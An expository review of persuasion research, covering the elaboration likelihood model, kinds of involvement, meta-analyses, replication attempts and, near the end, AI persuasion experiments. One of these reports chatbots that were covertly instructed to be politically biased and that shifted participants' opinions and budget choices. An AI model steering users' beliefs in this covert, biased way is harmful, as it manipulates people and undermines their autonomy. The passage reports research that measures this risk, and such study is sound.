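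Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the classic experiments gave cues an unfair advantage with this audience. In the 1981 experiment, a short statement identified the source before students heard eight developed arguments. They reviewed 13 prominent experiments in the two-route tradition and judged the cue easier to process in every one, and it usually came first. But they also report that the cue and the arguments were about equally long in two of the experiments, including Chaiken's from 1980, so length cannot explain all the earlier results.

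To test their view, they made the cue long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of David Whittaker and then his letter in favour of the comprehensive exam. The résumé presented him either as an expert on university curricula or as a specialist in physical education for young children. Students whose own university might adopt the exam the next year were 1.17 points more favourable to it, on a scale from −4 to +4, when Whittaker was the curriculum expert. When the exam was planned only for universities in another region, students were 0.53 points less favourable if he was the curriculum expert, a difference that could be due to chance. Here the source mattered more to students with a stake in the exam, the reverse of the 1981 result.

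In another experiment, all the students had a stake, but some had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. When Whittaker's background was described in about 50 words, remembering the number did not reduce the influence of his expertise. When the description filled a page, his expertise made students 1.86 points more favourable if they could concentrate and 1.08 points less favourable if they could not. The reversal is odd, because distraction should only have removed the expert's advantage. Still, the result suggests that people need attention to make use of a long description of a source.

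Their most telling experiment had no cue at all. The researchers gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments for the exam, followed by a letter with six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. The figures show how much more favourable students were when a set was strong than when it was weak:

| | Two short arguments, read first | Six longer arguments, read second |
|---|---|---|
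| High involvement | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Low involvement | 1.27 | 0.08 |

The short arguments had the same pattern of effects as the expert source had in 1981. The experiment can't show whether their length or their position mattered, because they were both shorter and earlier than the other arguments, and the interaction for the short arguments was only just significant. Even so, the experiment shows that the classic crossover can appear when every piece of evidence is an argument.

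Defenders of two routes can answer the résumé experiments by saying that Whittaker's expertise biased how students read his letter, which left room for bias because it mixed strong and weak arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by asking students to list their thoughts. In most of their tests, Whittaker's expertise worked through students' thoughts about the exam in general and new arguments they came up with themselves, rather than through their thoughts about the arguments in the letter.

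Kruglanski and Thompson concluded that this was not what their opponents meant by central processing. That reading seems too narrow, because elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's model includes the relevant ideas that people add themselves. In that model, information about a source can also act as an argument, and a page about a man's work on university curricula could do so for someone who reads the page carefully.

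The bias explanation cannot apply to the experiment without a cue, but the two-route model is still consistent with that result. Elaboration is a matter of degree, so a student with no stake might weigh two short arguments and lose interest before the long letter. On this account, involvement matters largely because it changes how much people process, which is close to what Kruglanski and Thompson argued.

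Researchers still disagree about whether some persuasion differs in kind from weighing arguments, or only in thoroughness. When someone agrees because a list has nine items, the content of the items plays no part in the decision, so the person isn't just weighing them less thoroughly. Kruglanski and Thompson can answer that the person is still reasoning from a premise, namely that a good case has many reasons behind it. Their account has more trouble with another of Petty and Cacioppo's examples, in which people come to like a proposal because they heard it over a pleasant lunch. If the good mood simply carries over to the proposal, people come to like it without inferring anything from a premise.

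An experimenter can address the problem of length without choosing between the theories. If a short cue sways uninvolved people more than a long set of arguments does, they may have responded to the cue because it was short. An effect of argument quality also doesn't prove that people read closely, since students with no stake responded to one-line arguments about both razors and exams.

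## Is low involvement the same as having no firm opinion?

In the pension example, one employee has a stake in the move and the other, who is leaving next month, has none, but neither had thought about pension providers before the memo arrived. A former union official whose pension comes from elsewhere would also have no stake, but if she had spent years campaigning against outside providers, a memo would be unlikely to change her mind. She and the departing employee would differ in opinion strength, which is how firmly a person already holds a view.

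A person can have a stake in an issue without having a firm opinion about it, and vice versa. The classic experiments varied only the stake. Most of the students in them had weak opinions, including those who believed the policy might affect them.

### Three kinds of involvement

Psychologists had used the word "involvement" for several different things. Johnson and Eagly sorted these out in their 1989 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 38 studies. They define involvement as the motivation people feel when an attitude connects with part of their self-image, which may be their values, their goals or the impression they make on others.

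Value-relevant involvement is the degree to which an issue is tied to a person's lasting values. Someone may feel it about abortion without ever expecting to face the decision herself. Social judgment theory, which dealt with this kind of involvement, divides the possible positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those she rejects and those she has no feelings about. When her values are involved, she rejects a wide range of positions and is neutral about very few, so a message that opposes her view will probably argue for a position she already rejects.

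Johnson and Eagly renamed issue involvement "outcome-relevant involvement" because they thought the original name was too broad for what experimenters had varied, such as whether a student might have to pass an exam to graduate.

Impression-relevant involvement is a concern with how one's opinion will look to other people. In 1960 Philip Zimbardo varied it by telling some students that their position would reveal a great deal about them, and others that it would reveal nothing. Johnson and Eagly also put Chaiken's first 1980 experiment in this group, because her involved students expected to discuss the topic rather than to live with the new policy. People who expect an audience may listen closely but prefer a moderate position they can defend.

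For each study, Johnson and Eagly subtracted the average persuasion of the less involved group from that of the more involved group and divided the result by the standard deviation. They also asked 182 students to rate the arguments, so that they could compare strong messages with weak ones. A negative number means that involved people were less persuaded:

| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
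|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

(Two studies varied two kinds of involvement and count twice.)

If scores follow a bell curve, −0.48 means the average person whose values were involved was less persuaded than about 68% of those whose values were not. The overall effect of having a stake is close to zero only because a stake raised agreement with strong messages and lowered it with weak ones.

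Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows how much more argument strength mattered to involved people than to uninvolved people. For a stake in the outcome, the difference is 0.31 − (−0.26) = 0.57 standard deviations. For values it is −0.28 − (−0.58) = 0.30, so people whose values were involved were harder to persuade, but strong arguments still worked better on them than weak ones. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the weak arguments in the value studies were stronger than those in the outcome studies. The strong arguments were about equally strong in both, and with those, a stake in the outcome increased persuasion while involvement of values reduced it.

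The figure of −0.26 is the less reliable half of the result for people with a stake. Johnson and Eagly had to remove 4 of the 17 effects behind it before the rest were consistent, and results also differed between research groups. Johnson and Eagly suggest that involved people who hear a poor case may reserve judgment and wait for better information.

### What the students already knew

Johnson and Eagly also estimated how much participants knew about each issue beforehand. Participants knew little or nothing in 15 of the 20 outcome-relevant studies and had moderate knowledge in the other five. Sixteen of these 20 studies used campus issues, and 11 of those used the comprehensive exam. By contrast, 9 of the 15 value-relevant studies used issues that people knew a good deal about, such as abortion or the Vietnam War.

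Students who might face the exam therefore had little basis for an opinion either. They probably disliked the idea, and could have marked a scale if asked. But Johnson and Eagly suspect that many such answers reflect what the political scientist Philip Converse called a "nonattitude", an opinion that barely exists until someone asks for it.

These same students responded most to the quality of the arguments. People can therefore take the central route on a weakly held claim, one they know little about and have no firm prior opinion on, if they have a stake in it. A weak opinion leaves room for persuasion, but it doesn't determine whether arguments or cues will persuade.

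The lack of knowledge also limits what we can learn from the experiments about firmer opinions. Johnson and Eagly think that a stake may have its effects mainly when people are forming an attitude, and that these effects may disappear when people already have one to defend. A 1988 master's thesis by A. Liberman is consistent with this. It concerned a proposal to replace multiple-choice exams with essay exams, a subject on which students had years of experience. Strong arguments were less persuasive to students with a stake than to students without one, the reverse of the usual result. Johnson and Eagly suggest that students trusted their own experience over arguments that they admitted were strong. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact for one unusual study.

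Having a personal stake in an issue may also create an opinion about it. A student who learns that her university might introduce an exam may come to oppose the exam before hearing any arguments. The small survey that accompanied the 1981 experiment found no sign of this effect but could easily have missed it.

### One kind of involvement or three?

Petty and Cacioppo replied to the meta-analysis in 1990, arguing that the types of involvement reduce to one construct, personal relevance, which makes people think more whatever its origin. On this view, people whose values are involved resist persuasion because they also tend to have a firm prior attitude and the knowledge to defend it. They think hard about the message, but with a bias towards the view they already hold.

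This explanation could apply to the value-relevant studies. Ten of the 15 sorted people into high and low involvement by their own answers about the issue, instead of assigning them. Three more gave the two groups different issues. People whose values were involved may well have known more, felt surer of their position and had counterarguments ready.

Johnson and Eagly defended the distinction in a reply the same year. In their original article, they had already conceded that biased thinking could in principle reduce value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement to a single construct, but they called that step premature because nobody had tested the assumptions it required. They also pointed out that researchers had varied value-relevant involvement in many ways, so a critic would have to explain what went wrong with each method and show that these flaws mattered more than the values themselves.

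Later evidence from questionnaires supports keeping the types separate, at least as descriptions of what people feel. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, asked 283 students about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. The answers separated into the three types. Outcome-relevant involvement was most closely linked to seeking information, as one would expect of people who want to make a good decision. Both value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement were associated with more extreme attitudes, which suggests that stakes and strong opinions often occur together outside the laboratory. These results leave open whether values change how people respond to a message when knowledge and prior attitudes are equal.

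Having a stake in an issue differs from having a firm opinion on it, whether Petty and Cacioppo or Johnson and Eagly are right. Results for students with a stake in an unfamiliar exam are therefore a poor guide to how people with settled views will react. The dispute is over whether part of the −0.48 is an effect of opinion strength, as Petty and Cacioppo argue, or whether values have a separate effect, as Johnson and Eagly argue.

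### Prior knowledge and prior attitudes

Eagly supervised a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, that tested this more directly. Its two experiments varied students' stake in an issue. In both, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among students with a stake, as in the classic studies. But in the first experiment, this pattern appeared only among students who said they knew little about the topic. Students who call themselves knowledgeable may differ from the others in many ways, so the second experiment varied knowledge experimentally, with the same result.

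This does not fit easily with a simple reading of the elaboration likelihood model, in which knowledge helps people judge arguments. Informed students might have scrutinised the message whether or not they had a stake, or they might have relied on what they already believed in both cases. Either would remove the extra effect of a stake, but only in the second case would the arguments have lost their force. People can also learn a good deal about a proposal without forming a firm opinion on it.

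The heuristic-systematic model could explain why a stake might matter more to people without a view. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain, careful thinking gives people more confidence in a judgment than a rule of thumb does, but it takes more time and effort. In this model, people put in as much effort as they need to feel sure enough. A stake makes them want more confidence, and those who already have an attitude start with more of it.

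Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader wants to be 40% confident in her judgment when she has no stake in an issue and 80% confident when she does. If she has no view and starts at 10%, she needs to gain 30 points without a stake and 70 with one. A rule such as "experts know best" might give her 30 points but not 70. If she already has a firm view and starts at 70%, she needs to gain nothing without a stake and only 10 points with one. The stake therefore adds 40 points to what she needs in the first case and 10 in the second. This assumes that she only wants to be right. If she also wants to protect her existing view, a stake could make her think harder about how to reject the message.

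Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility* (2010), examined how prior attitudes change the effect of a cue. Their meta-analysis pooled 53 sets of results from about 4,500 people. In every study, researchers gave some people a message from a credible source and others the same message from a source that lacked credibility, then measured attitudes at least twice.

Kumkale and colleagues inferred from the topic whether people already had an attitude. They assumed that people did on abortion or gun control, and did not on a fictitious product or on peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. They estimated knowledge separately, because someone can know a lot about mobile phones without having a view on a new brand, or prefer a presidential candidate without knowing the details of the candidate's policies. The figures show the advantage of the credible source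 in standard deviations:

| Prior attitude | Prior knowledge | Straight after the message | At the later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Little or moderate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No | High | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Yes | Little or moderate | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Yes | High | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source mattered most to people who had neither an attitude nor much knowledge. Its effect was less than half as large among people with similar knowledge who already had an attitude. Kumkale and colleagues also conclude that knowledge makes a difference only when people have no attitude, but the evidence for this is weaker. Knowledge reduced the source's effect by 0.29 among people without an attitude and by 0.09 among people with one, and the published margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

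The largest effect also shrank the most, from 0.75 to 0.35 by the later measurement, which came about two weeks after the message on average. In some studies, some people received the message with no information about its source, and their attitudes faded by only 0.07. This fits the expectation that attitudes based on a cue fade faster than those based on arguments. A test of a weakly held claim can therefore overstate how much influence a source will have two weeks later.

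In 1993 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether cues could change an existing attitude. One group, led by Mark Hamilton, thought that the peripheral route described only how people form new attitudes. Petty and his co-authors replied that a source's effect should not depend on prior attitudes at all. The meta-analysis supports neither position in full. Sources still influenced people who already had attitudes, but less. Among those people, the source's effect was almost the same with a stake (0.33) as without one (0.31), whereas the elaboration likelihood model predicts a smaller effect for people with a stake.

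The studies being compared differed in many other ways, and few varied the quality of the arguments. The comparisons are better evidence about when a source matters than about whether people were weighing the arguments.

### Stake against prior opinion

Putting the two distinctions together gives four situations. The predictions are strongest in the left-hand column, where most of the experiments lie.

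| | Weak prior opinion | Firm prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | A graduation exam planned for ten years' time. Arguments: small effect. Cues: large effect that fades. | Capital punishment, for a student whom it will never affect. Arguments: limited effect. Cues: modest effect. |
| Real stake | A graduation exam that may arrive next year. Arguments: large effect. Cues: usually a small effect. | Tuition fees, for students already protesting against a rise. Arguments: limited effect, with a biased reading likely. Cues: modest effect. |

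Many AI persuasion experiments also appear to test people with **no stake and a weak opinion**. In the 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, cues swayed students in this position more than arguments did. Cues can also work when there are no arguments. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) found that people rated short statements and headlines as more likely to be true if the source was credible, and also if they had seen them before, and the two effects added together. Simple arguments can matter too, as in the razor study by Petty and colleagues.

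The classic experiments predict that arguments will matter most when people have a real stake but a weak opinion. The meta-analysis of sources seems to contradict this, since it gives an effect of 0.73 for people with a stake and no prior attitude, slightly above the 0.62 for people with neither. But the 0.73 comes from a single study of 80 people, who knew a lot about the subject and received the message more than once, and its margin of error runs from 0.28 to 1.18. That is too little evidence to overturn the classic result, though the experiment with David Whittaker's page-long résumé also found that a source can sway people with a stake.

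People can hold firm opinions on issues in which they have no personal stake. Most people have a view on capital punishment, for example, but very few expect it to affect them. In two 1966 experiments on this topic that Kumkale and colleagues include, a credible source had an advantage of between 0.26 and 0.41. The effect of arguments is harder to predict. The 1989 meta-analysis suggests that when an opinion rests on a person's values, strong arguments will meet less resistance than weak ones, but will still persuade that person less than someone whose values are not involved. Few of these studies tested firm opinions that don't rest on values.

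Some experiments combine a real stake with a firm opinion. The essay-exam study is one, and a 1970 experiment by Ramon Rhine and Laurence Severance on higher tuition fees at the University of California is another. Students there had already marched on the State Capitol over the issue, and the message persuaded them much less than a message on a less involving topic persuaded other students. Johnson and Eagly classed the experiment as value-relevant because of the public dispute, even though a rise would have cost the students money. The students probably had a stake, relevant values, knowledge and a firm opinion all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these made them hard to persuade.

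## How well have the classic findings held up?

The 1981 experiment found both interactions that the elaboration likelihood model predicts, but each of its eight groups had only about 18 students. Small experiments often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. We should therefore work out what an experiment of that size could detect before asking whether other researchers found the same thing.

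### What 145 students could show

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching that takes more people for an interaction than for a simple difference, because an interaction combines four group averages and the random error in each.

Suppose that each of the four groups, or cells, has n people, and that we measure everything in standard deviations within a cell. Each average then has a variance of 1/n and the interaction has a variance of 4/n, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 2/√n. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true interaction, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four experiments in five get there. Setting d = 2.8 × 2/√n and rearranging gives:

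n = 31.4 / d²

Testing either interaction in the 1981 experiment means averaging over the third factor, which leaves 145 / 4, or about 36 students per cell. The smallest interaction the experiment could reliably detect was therefore √(31.4 / 36) = 0.93. Both interactions it reported were smaller, at about 0.82 for argument quality and 0.66 for the source when measured against the spread of scores within cells, as the formula requires. Measured against the spread among all the students, they were 0.77 and 0.59.

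If both interactions are real and exactly that large, a second experiment of the same size would have about a 69% chance of detecting the one for arguments and a 51% chance of detecting the one for the source. It would detect both only about one time in three, so a single failure to repeat the result would be weak evidence against the model.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the size of the original effects. With so few students, an observed interaction had to be at least about 0.66 to reach significance. If the true interaction were 0.3, any significant result would have been more than twice the true size.

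Other experiments were often smaller still. The median study of people's stakes in the meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly had 80 participants. The table shows what an experiment with four equal cells can reliably detect:

| Interaction, in standard deviations | People per cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.93 | 36 | 145 |
| 0.57 | 97 | 388 |
| 0.30 | 349 | 1,396 |

The third row shows the average interaction between a stake and argument strength in that meta-analysis. If that average is about right, checking the 1981 result for arguments would require more than two and a half times as many students as the original study had.

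### Who ran the experiments

The average of 0.57 comes from many small studies whose results differed widely by research group. Johnson and Eagly found that Petty, Cacioppo and their associates had obtained the predicted pattern, while other researchers had obtained it weakly or not at all. For convenience, they called the first group the "Ohio State researchers". The group included Michael Leippe, who had taken his PhD at Ohio State in the late 1970s and whose study with Roger Elkin had found an especially large effect. Moving that study to the other group, or leaving it out, made little difference.

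For each group of researchers, they then tested whether the effect of having a stake became more positive as the arguments got stronger. Among the Ohio State studies it did. Each extra point of argument strength, on a 15-point scale, raised the effect of a stake by 0.30 standard deviations. Among the others, the slope was −0.04, which chance could easily explain. The averages show the same contrast:

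| | Effect of a stake, strong arguments | Effect of a stake, weak arguments | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Combining the published margins of error puts the other researchers' interaction between about −0.10 and 0.36. That range is probably too narrow, since some of their studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. Still, their results fit a modest interaction, or none, much better than one of 1.14. A single experiment would need more than 7,400 people to reliably detect an interaction of 0.13.

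Johnson and Eagly looked for an explanation and did not find one. Students who rated the arguments saw no larger gap in quality between strong and weak arguments in the Ohio State materials, though the original participants may have seen them differently. The other researchers had not relied on more familiar topics either. Five studies used topics that participants knew something about, and the Ohio State group had run two of them.

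The meta-analysis could not test two remaining explanations. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at convincing students that they had a stake, though the procedures looked much alike on paper and many of the studies had no suitable check on this. If they were, 1.14 is closer to the effect of a real stake. Or they may have withheld their weaker results, while researchers less committed to the theory published theirs. In that case, 1.14 is inflated and the true effect is nearer 0.13.

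Johnson and Eagly also cautioned that they were comparing types of involvement, not testing the elaboration likelihood model. To test the model, they would have compared strong with weak arguments separately among people with and without a stake, a comparison Petty and Cacioppo considered more important to their theory. Strong arguments could therefore have had a large advantage among involved students in every laboratory without the meta-analysis showing it. The choice of comparison matters less for the interaction, which is the same whether one first subtracts weak from strong or uninvolved from involved. In the 1981 data, for example, a stake raised agreement with the strong message by 0.49 and lowered it with the weak one by 0.29, which gives the same 0.77 apart from rounding.

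Later results from outside Ohio State are mixed. A Purdue dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, found the predicted interaction, but only among students who knew little about the topic. In the Netherlands, Hustinx and colleagues found no interaction between involvement and either the desirability or the likelihood of the promised outcomes. A 2003 experiment by the same group had similar results.

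### Many Labs 3 and need for cognition

The best-known attempt to repeat work from this tradition involved need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the original 1983 experiment, by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, people who enjoyed such thinking responded more to the quality of the arguments than people who did not.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated it as one of ten effects tested with students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether results change over a semester, and they deliberately included some effects that they thought might be fragile. Only three of the ten original results replicated.

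The argument experiment had 2,365 participants. Students found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but those with a high need for cognition distinguished between them no more than other students did. In the 1983 original, the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings that was not due to other factors. In the new data it accounted for practically none, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.2%. None of the 20 sites found a significant interaction.

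The finding that failed to replicate was about a personality trait rather than issue involvement. The proposal concerned the students' own university, so every group had a stake in it, and the experiment could not show whether having a stake makes a difference. The failure still bears on the wider theory because, in the model, both the trait and issue involvement motivate people to think.

Argument quality itself also had a much smaller effect than in the original study, accounting for 3.3% of the variation instead of 59%. By a rough conversion, the strong arguments' advantage fell from 2.4 standard deviations to 0.37. If readers as a whole see little difference between two sets of arguments, keen thinkers have less of a difference to notice.

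*Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed", presumably because the effect of argument quality replicated but its interaction with need for cognition did not.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the project's methodological choices had predictably affected its results. To save time, Ebersole and colleagues had measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the 34 in the 1982 scale. Their short version had a reliability of 0.67, where 1 would mean no random error. That alone should have cut the share of variation explained by only roughly a third from the original 17%, which would still leave a large effect. The students' stake in the proposal could also have reduced the effect. According to the model, a personal stake should make even people who dislike thinking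 pay attention to the arguments, which would narrow the gap between them and everyone else.

Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of the suspected problems in 2017 by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one. They found the predicted interaction only with the revised version. This is fair evidence that the 2016 result was due to the procedure, but it came from one team, which included Petty, who co-developed the theory.

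In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. With the revised procedure, they too found the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality (p < 0.001). Its f², the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained, was 0.025, compared with about 0.20 in the 1983 original. The new margin of error ran from 0.006 to 0.056, which excludes both the original figure and the estimate from Luttrell and his co-authors.

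An f² of 0.025 is not trivial. It means that the strong arguments' advantage was roughly 0.6 standard deviations larger among people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition than among people one standard deviation below. The original figure corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations.

Ebersole and colleagues found no significant evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135). This is only limited evidence that the procedures worked equally well, because comparing two interactions takes twice as many people per cell as testing one. If the researchers divided their participants evenly among the eight cells, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 or more, roughly the size of the whole interaction they had found. The procedure may still have mattered, and they recommended using the revised version with large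 samples in future work.

After this exchange, the prediction about need for cognition still looks reasonably well supported, though the effect is perhaps a third of its original size. The effects of having a stake in the issue could plausibly shrink by a similar amount in a large replication, but results for need for cognition can't establish that.

### Razors again

A direct test of issue involvement had a less favourable result. In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the 1983 razor study with 218 participants in Australia, 315 in the United Kingdom and 140 in the United States. They checked nine findings in each country, and only three of the 27 comparisons matched the original, all in the British data.

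Kerr and colleagues concluded that the model may not describe how consumers think in a digital world. Their own checks suggest a simpler explanation for much of the failure, which is that the manipulations worked less well than in the original study. In the original, 93% of the students who were due to choose a razor as their gift remembered this afterwards, compared with 75% in the United States, 70% in the United Kingdom and 50% in Australia. Similarly, 94% of the original participants recognised the celebrities, compared with 36% in Australia and the United States. Most British participants recognised theirs but liked them no better than the ordinary citizens.

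The arguments had also changed. Kerr and colleagues thought that claims such as a razor's ability to float would no longer be relevant, so they took new ones from manufacturers' websites and had a panel of experts match them to the originals. But Australian and American participants found the new "strong" arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones, so the experiment could hardly have tested whether involved people there respond more to good arguments.

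The British results are harder to dismiss, because participants there did judge the strong arguments more persuasive. Strong arguments raised opinions of the razor by about 0.80 points among participants with no stake and by 0.24 among those with one, the opposite of the predicted pattern. Kerr and colleagues treated this as a reversal because the effect was significant only among uninvolved people. But the interaction was not significant (p = 0.11), so the data do not establish that a stake made people less sensitive to arguments. The results do count against an effect as large as the 1983 interaction, which was about 1.4 standard deviations, because a sample of this size could reliably detect one of about 0.63. Some participants had forgotten which gift they would choose, which would weaken a real effect but should not reverse it.

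According to Kerr and colleagues, a 1990 study by Catherine Cole and others also followed the original closely, with slightly different products, and found little or no support for the model. Petty, Cacioppo and two co-authors had argued in 1987 that such failures most likely came from changing or leaving out critical features of the experiments.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, make this point more generally. We learn little about a theory from a replication whose result has several explanations, especially when a measure may work differently for the new participants. They argue that replicators should test those explanations, as researchers must when they report a new effect. This seems right, but it does not answer O'Keefe's complaint that the model's defenders can always blame the materials. Researchers can avoid this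 problem by pretesting the arguments on the new audience and agreeing beforehand on what would count as a fair test.

### The average result, and the missing experiment

The broadest evidence for the model is Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which compared the effects of argument quality under high and low elaboration. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that the meta-analysis's 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on chance results in a few experiments.

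The meta-analysis does not settle how much a personal stake matters. Researchers can also vary how much people think by distracting them or by comparing people who differ in need for cognition, so the model could do well on average even if involvement had only a modest effect. A meta-analysis also reflects any bias in what researchers chose to publish. Such bias was one of the explanations for the gap between Ohio State's results and everyone else's, and adding more published studies cannot rule it out.

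A direct test would repeat the 1981 experiment with a large sample and a preregistered plan. As of 2026, nobody appears to have done this for either the version that changes the date of a policy or the one that changes the university. Recent experiments still vary involvement, but they study other questions, such as how mood and emotional appeals affect the perceived strength of an argument.

The 1981 study is hard to repeat partly for practical reasons. Its cover story works only if students believe that their own university is considering the policy. Ebersole and colleagues left their version out of the online part of Many Labs 3 because it involved deception about a campus issue. A replication needs several hundred students at universities where the story is plausible, and about 1,400 if the true interaction is 0.3.

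The prediction about cues has been tested even less than the one about arguments. Johnson and Eagly averaged over differences between sources because too few studies had varied any single difference. Many Labs 3 tested only the prediction about arguments, and the celebrities in the new razor study were poor cues. The claim that people without a stake rely more on the source still rests largely on small experiments from the early 1980s.

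## What claims do AI persuasion experiments use, and what do participants have at stake?

Petty and colleagues needed a topic that students knew little about but would mind if it affected them, so they chose a compulsory exam. Researchers who test AI persuasion usually want to learn something else, such as whether a new model persuades better than an old one or a human writer. They also often choose topics on which people have no firm opinion, but they rarely control whether participants have a stake.

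### Why researchers avoid firm opinions

One reason to test persuasion on weakly held opinions is that they are easier to change. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave this reason in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). It chose 28 topics where "people may have less established views", such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and then rated their support again.

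Larger changes in opinion can also be detected with fewer participants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument moves weak opinions by 0.4 standard deviations and firm ones by 0.2. A researcher comparing people who read the argument with people who read nothing would need about 98 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on weak opinions, and about 392 per group for firm ones.

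In Anthropic's study, Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Axios, in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), pointed out that the study used less polarized issues, which left AI's effect on contentious debates unknown in an election year. Later studies have partly filled that gap. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on political issues with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

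Researchers also want to avoid doing harm. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people talk to chatbots without telling them that some were politically biased. The researchers chose "relatively neutral political topics" to "mitigate any potential long-term impact". In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they look for small changes in belief and behaviour that might indicate a larger risk.

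Invented claims make any harm from the persuasion easier to undo. Researchers who promoted a fictitious supplement can tell participants afterwards that it doesn't exist. If they argued against a real law, they can reveal that the chatbot was biased, but participants may not know which of its statements to discard. Invented claims can also serve a scientific purpose. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used fictional opinions to separate how an AI presents its advice from whether the advice is accurate.

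Experiments on weakly held claims can still put participants at risk, because someone who had never heard of a law before the experiment may leave knowing only a biased chatbot's account of it. Fisher and colleagues debriefed their participants and let them withdraw. None of them withdrew, but the researchers did not check whether the changes in opinion lasted.

### How weak were the opinions?

Participants may have views even on obscure topics, so Fisher and colleagues asked them beforehand what they knew and thought. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each discussed two topics with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. One topic was usually popular with liberals, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts trade in illegally taken wildlife. The other was usually popular with conservatives,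 either a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage.

The topics seem to have been unfamiliar, since 81% of opening questions asked what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger conservative shift in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on these topics, perhaps because the neutral one itself moved people in a liberal direction. The results were similar among participants who had said they knew nothing about the topics.

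Fisher and colleagues suggest that these shifts challenge earlier research in which deeply held political beliefs resisted change. Their topics were too obscure to provide much evidence for this. A Democrat who has never heard of covenant marriage may have no existing belief about it for a chatbot to overcome.

The other task is more relevant. The same people played a city mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, areas where the two parties' priorities differ. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These participants probably did have firm views about schools and policing, but a person can care a great deal about schools without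 having a firm view on whether an imaginary city should give them 30% or 35% of its spare money.

Anthropic recorded how much people supported each claim, but not how firmly they held that view. A rating of 4 out of 7 could come from someone who had weighed both sides for years or from someone who had never thought about the matter. Anthropic expected opinions on its topics to move more easily than opinions on polarized ones, but did not test this by comparing the two. Most ratings stayed the same or rose by one point.

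Weak opinions also make persuasion harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may report a change of opinion because they think the researchers expect one. To check for changes unrelated to persuasion, it showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. This check may be too easy to pass, because a participant who wants to be helpful can raise a rating on space exploration by a point but would feel foolish doing the same for the freezing point of water.

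*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used a better comparison. The researchers assigned a quarter of their 4,088 American participants to chat with an AI about travel and the rest to discuss policy proposals with it. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and did not ask them to persuade anyone.

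More than half of the 65 proposals concerned the behaviour of AI chatbots, such as whether they should seem human, and the others concerned American politics. Participants' ratings changed by an average of 1.30 points after discussions about chatbots and 0.94 after discussions about politics. Some of the larger change on chatbots, the newer subject, may be random variation rather than persuasion. The averages count movement in either direction, so they include random changes in the answers of people who barely have an opinion. One reason to suspect this is that about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, whichever subject they had discussed.

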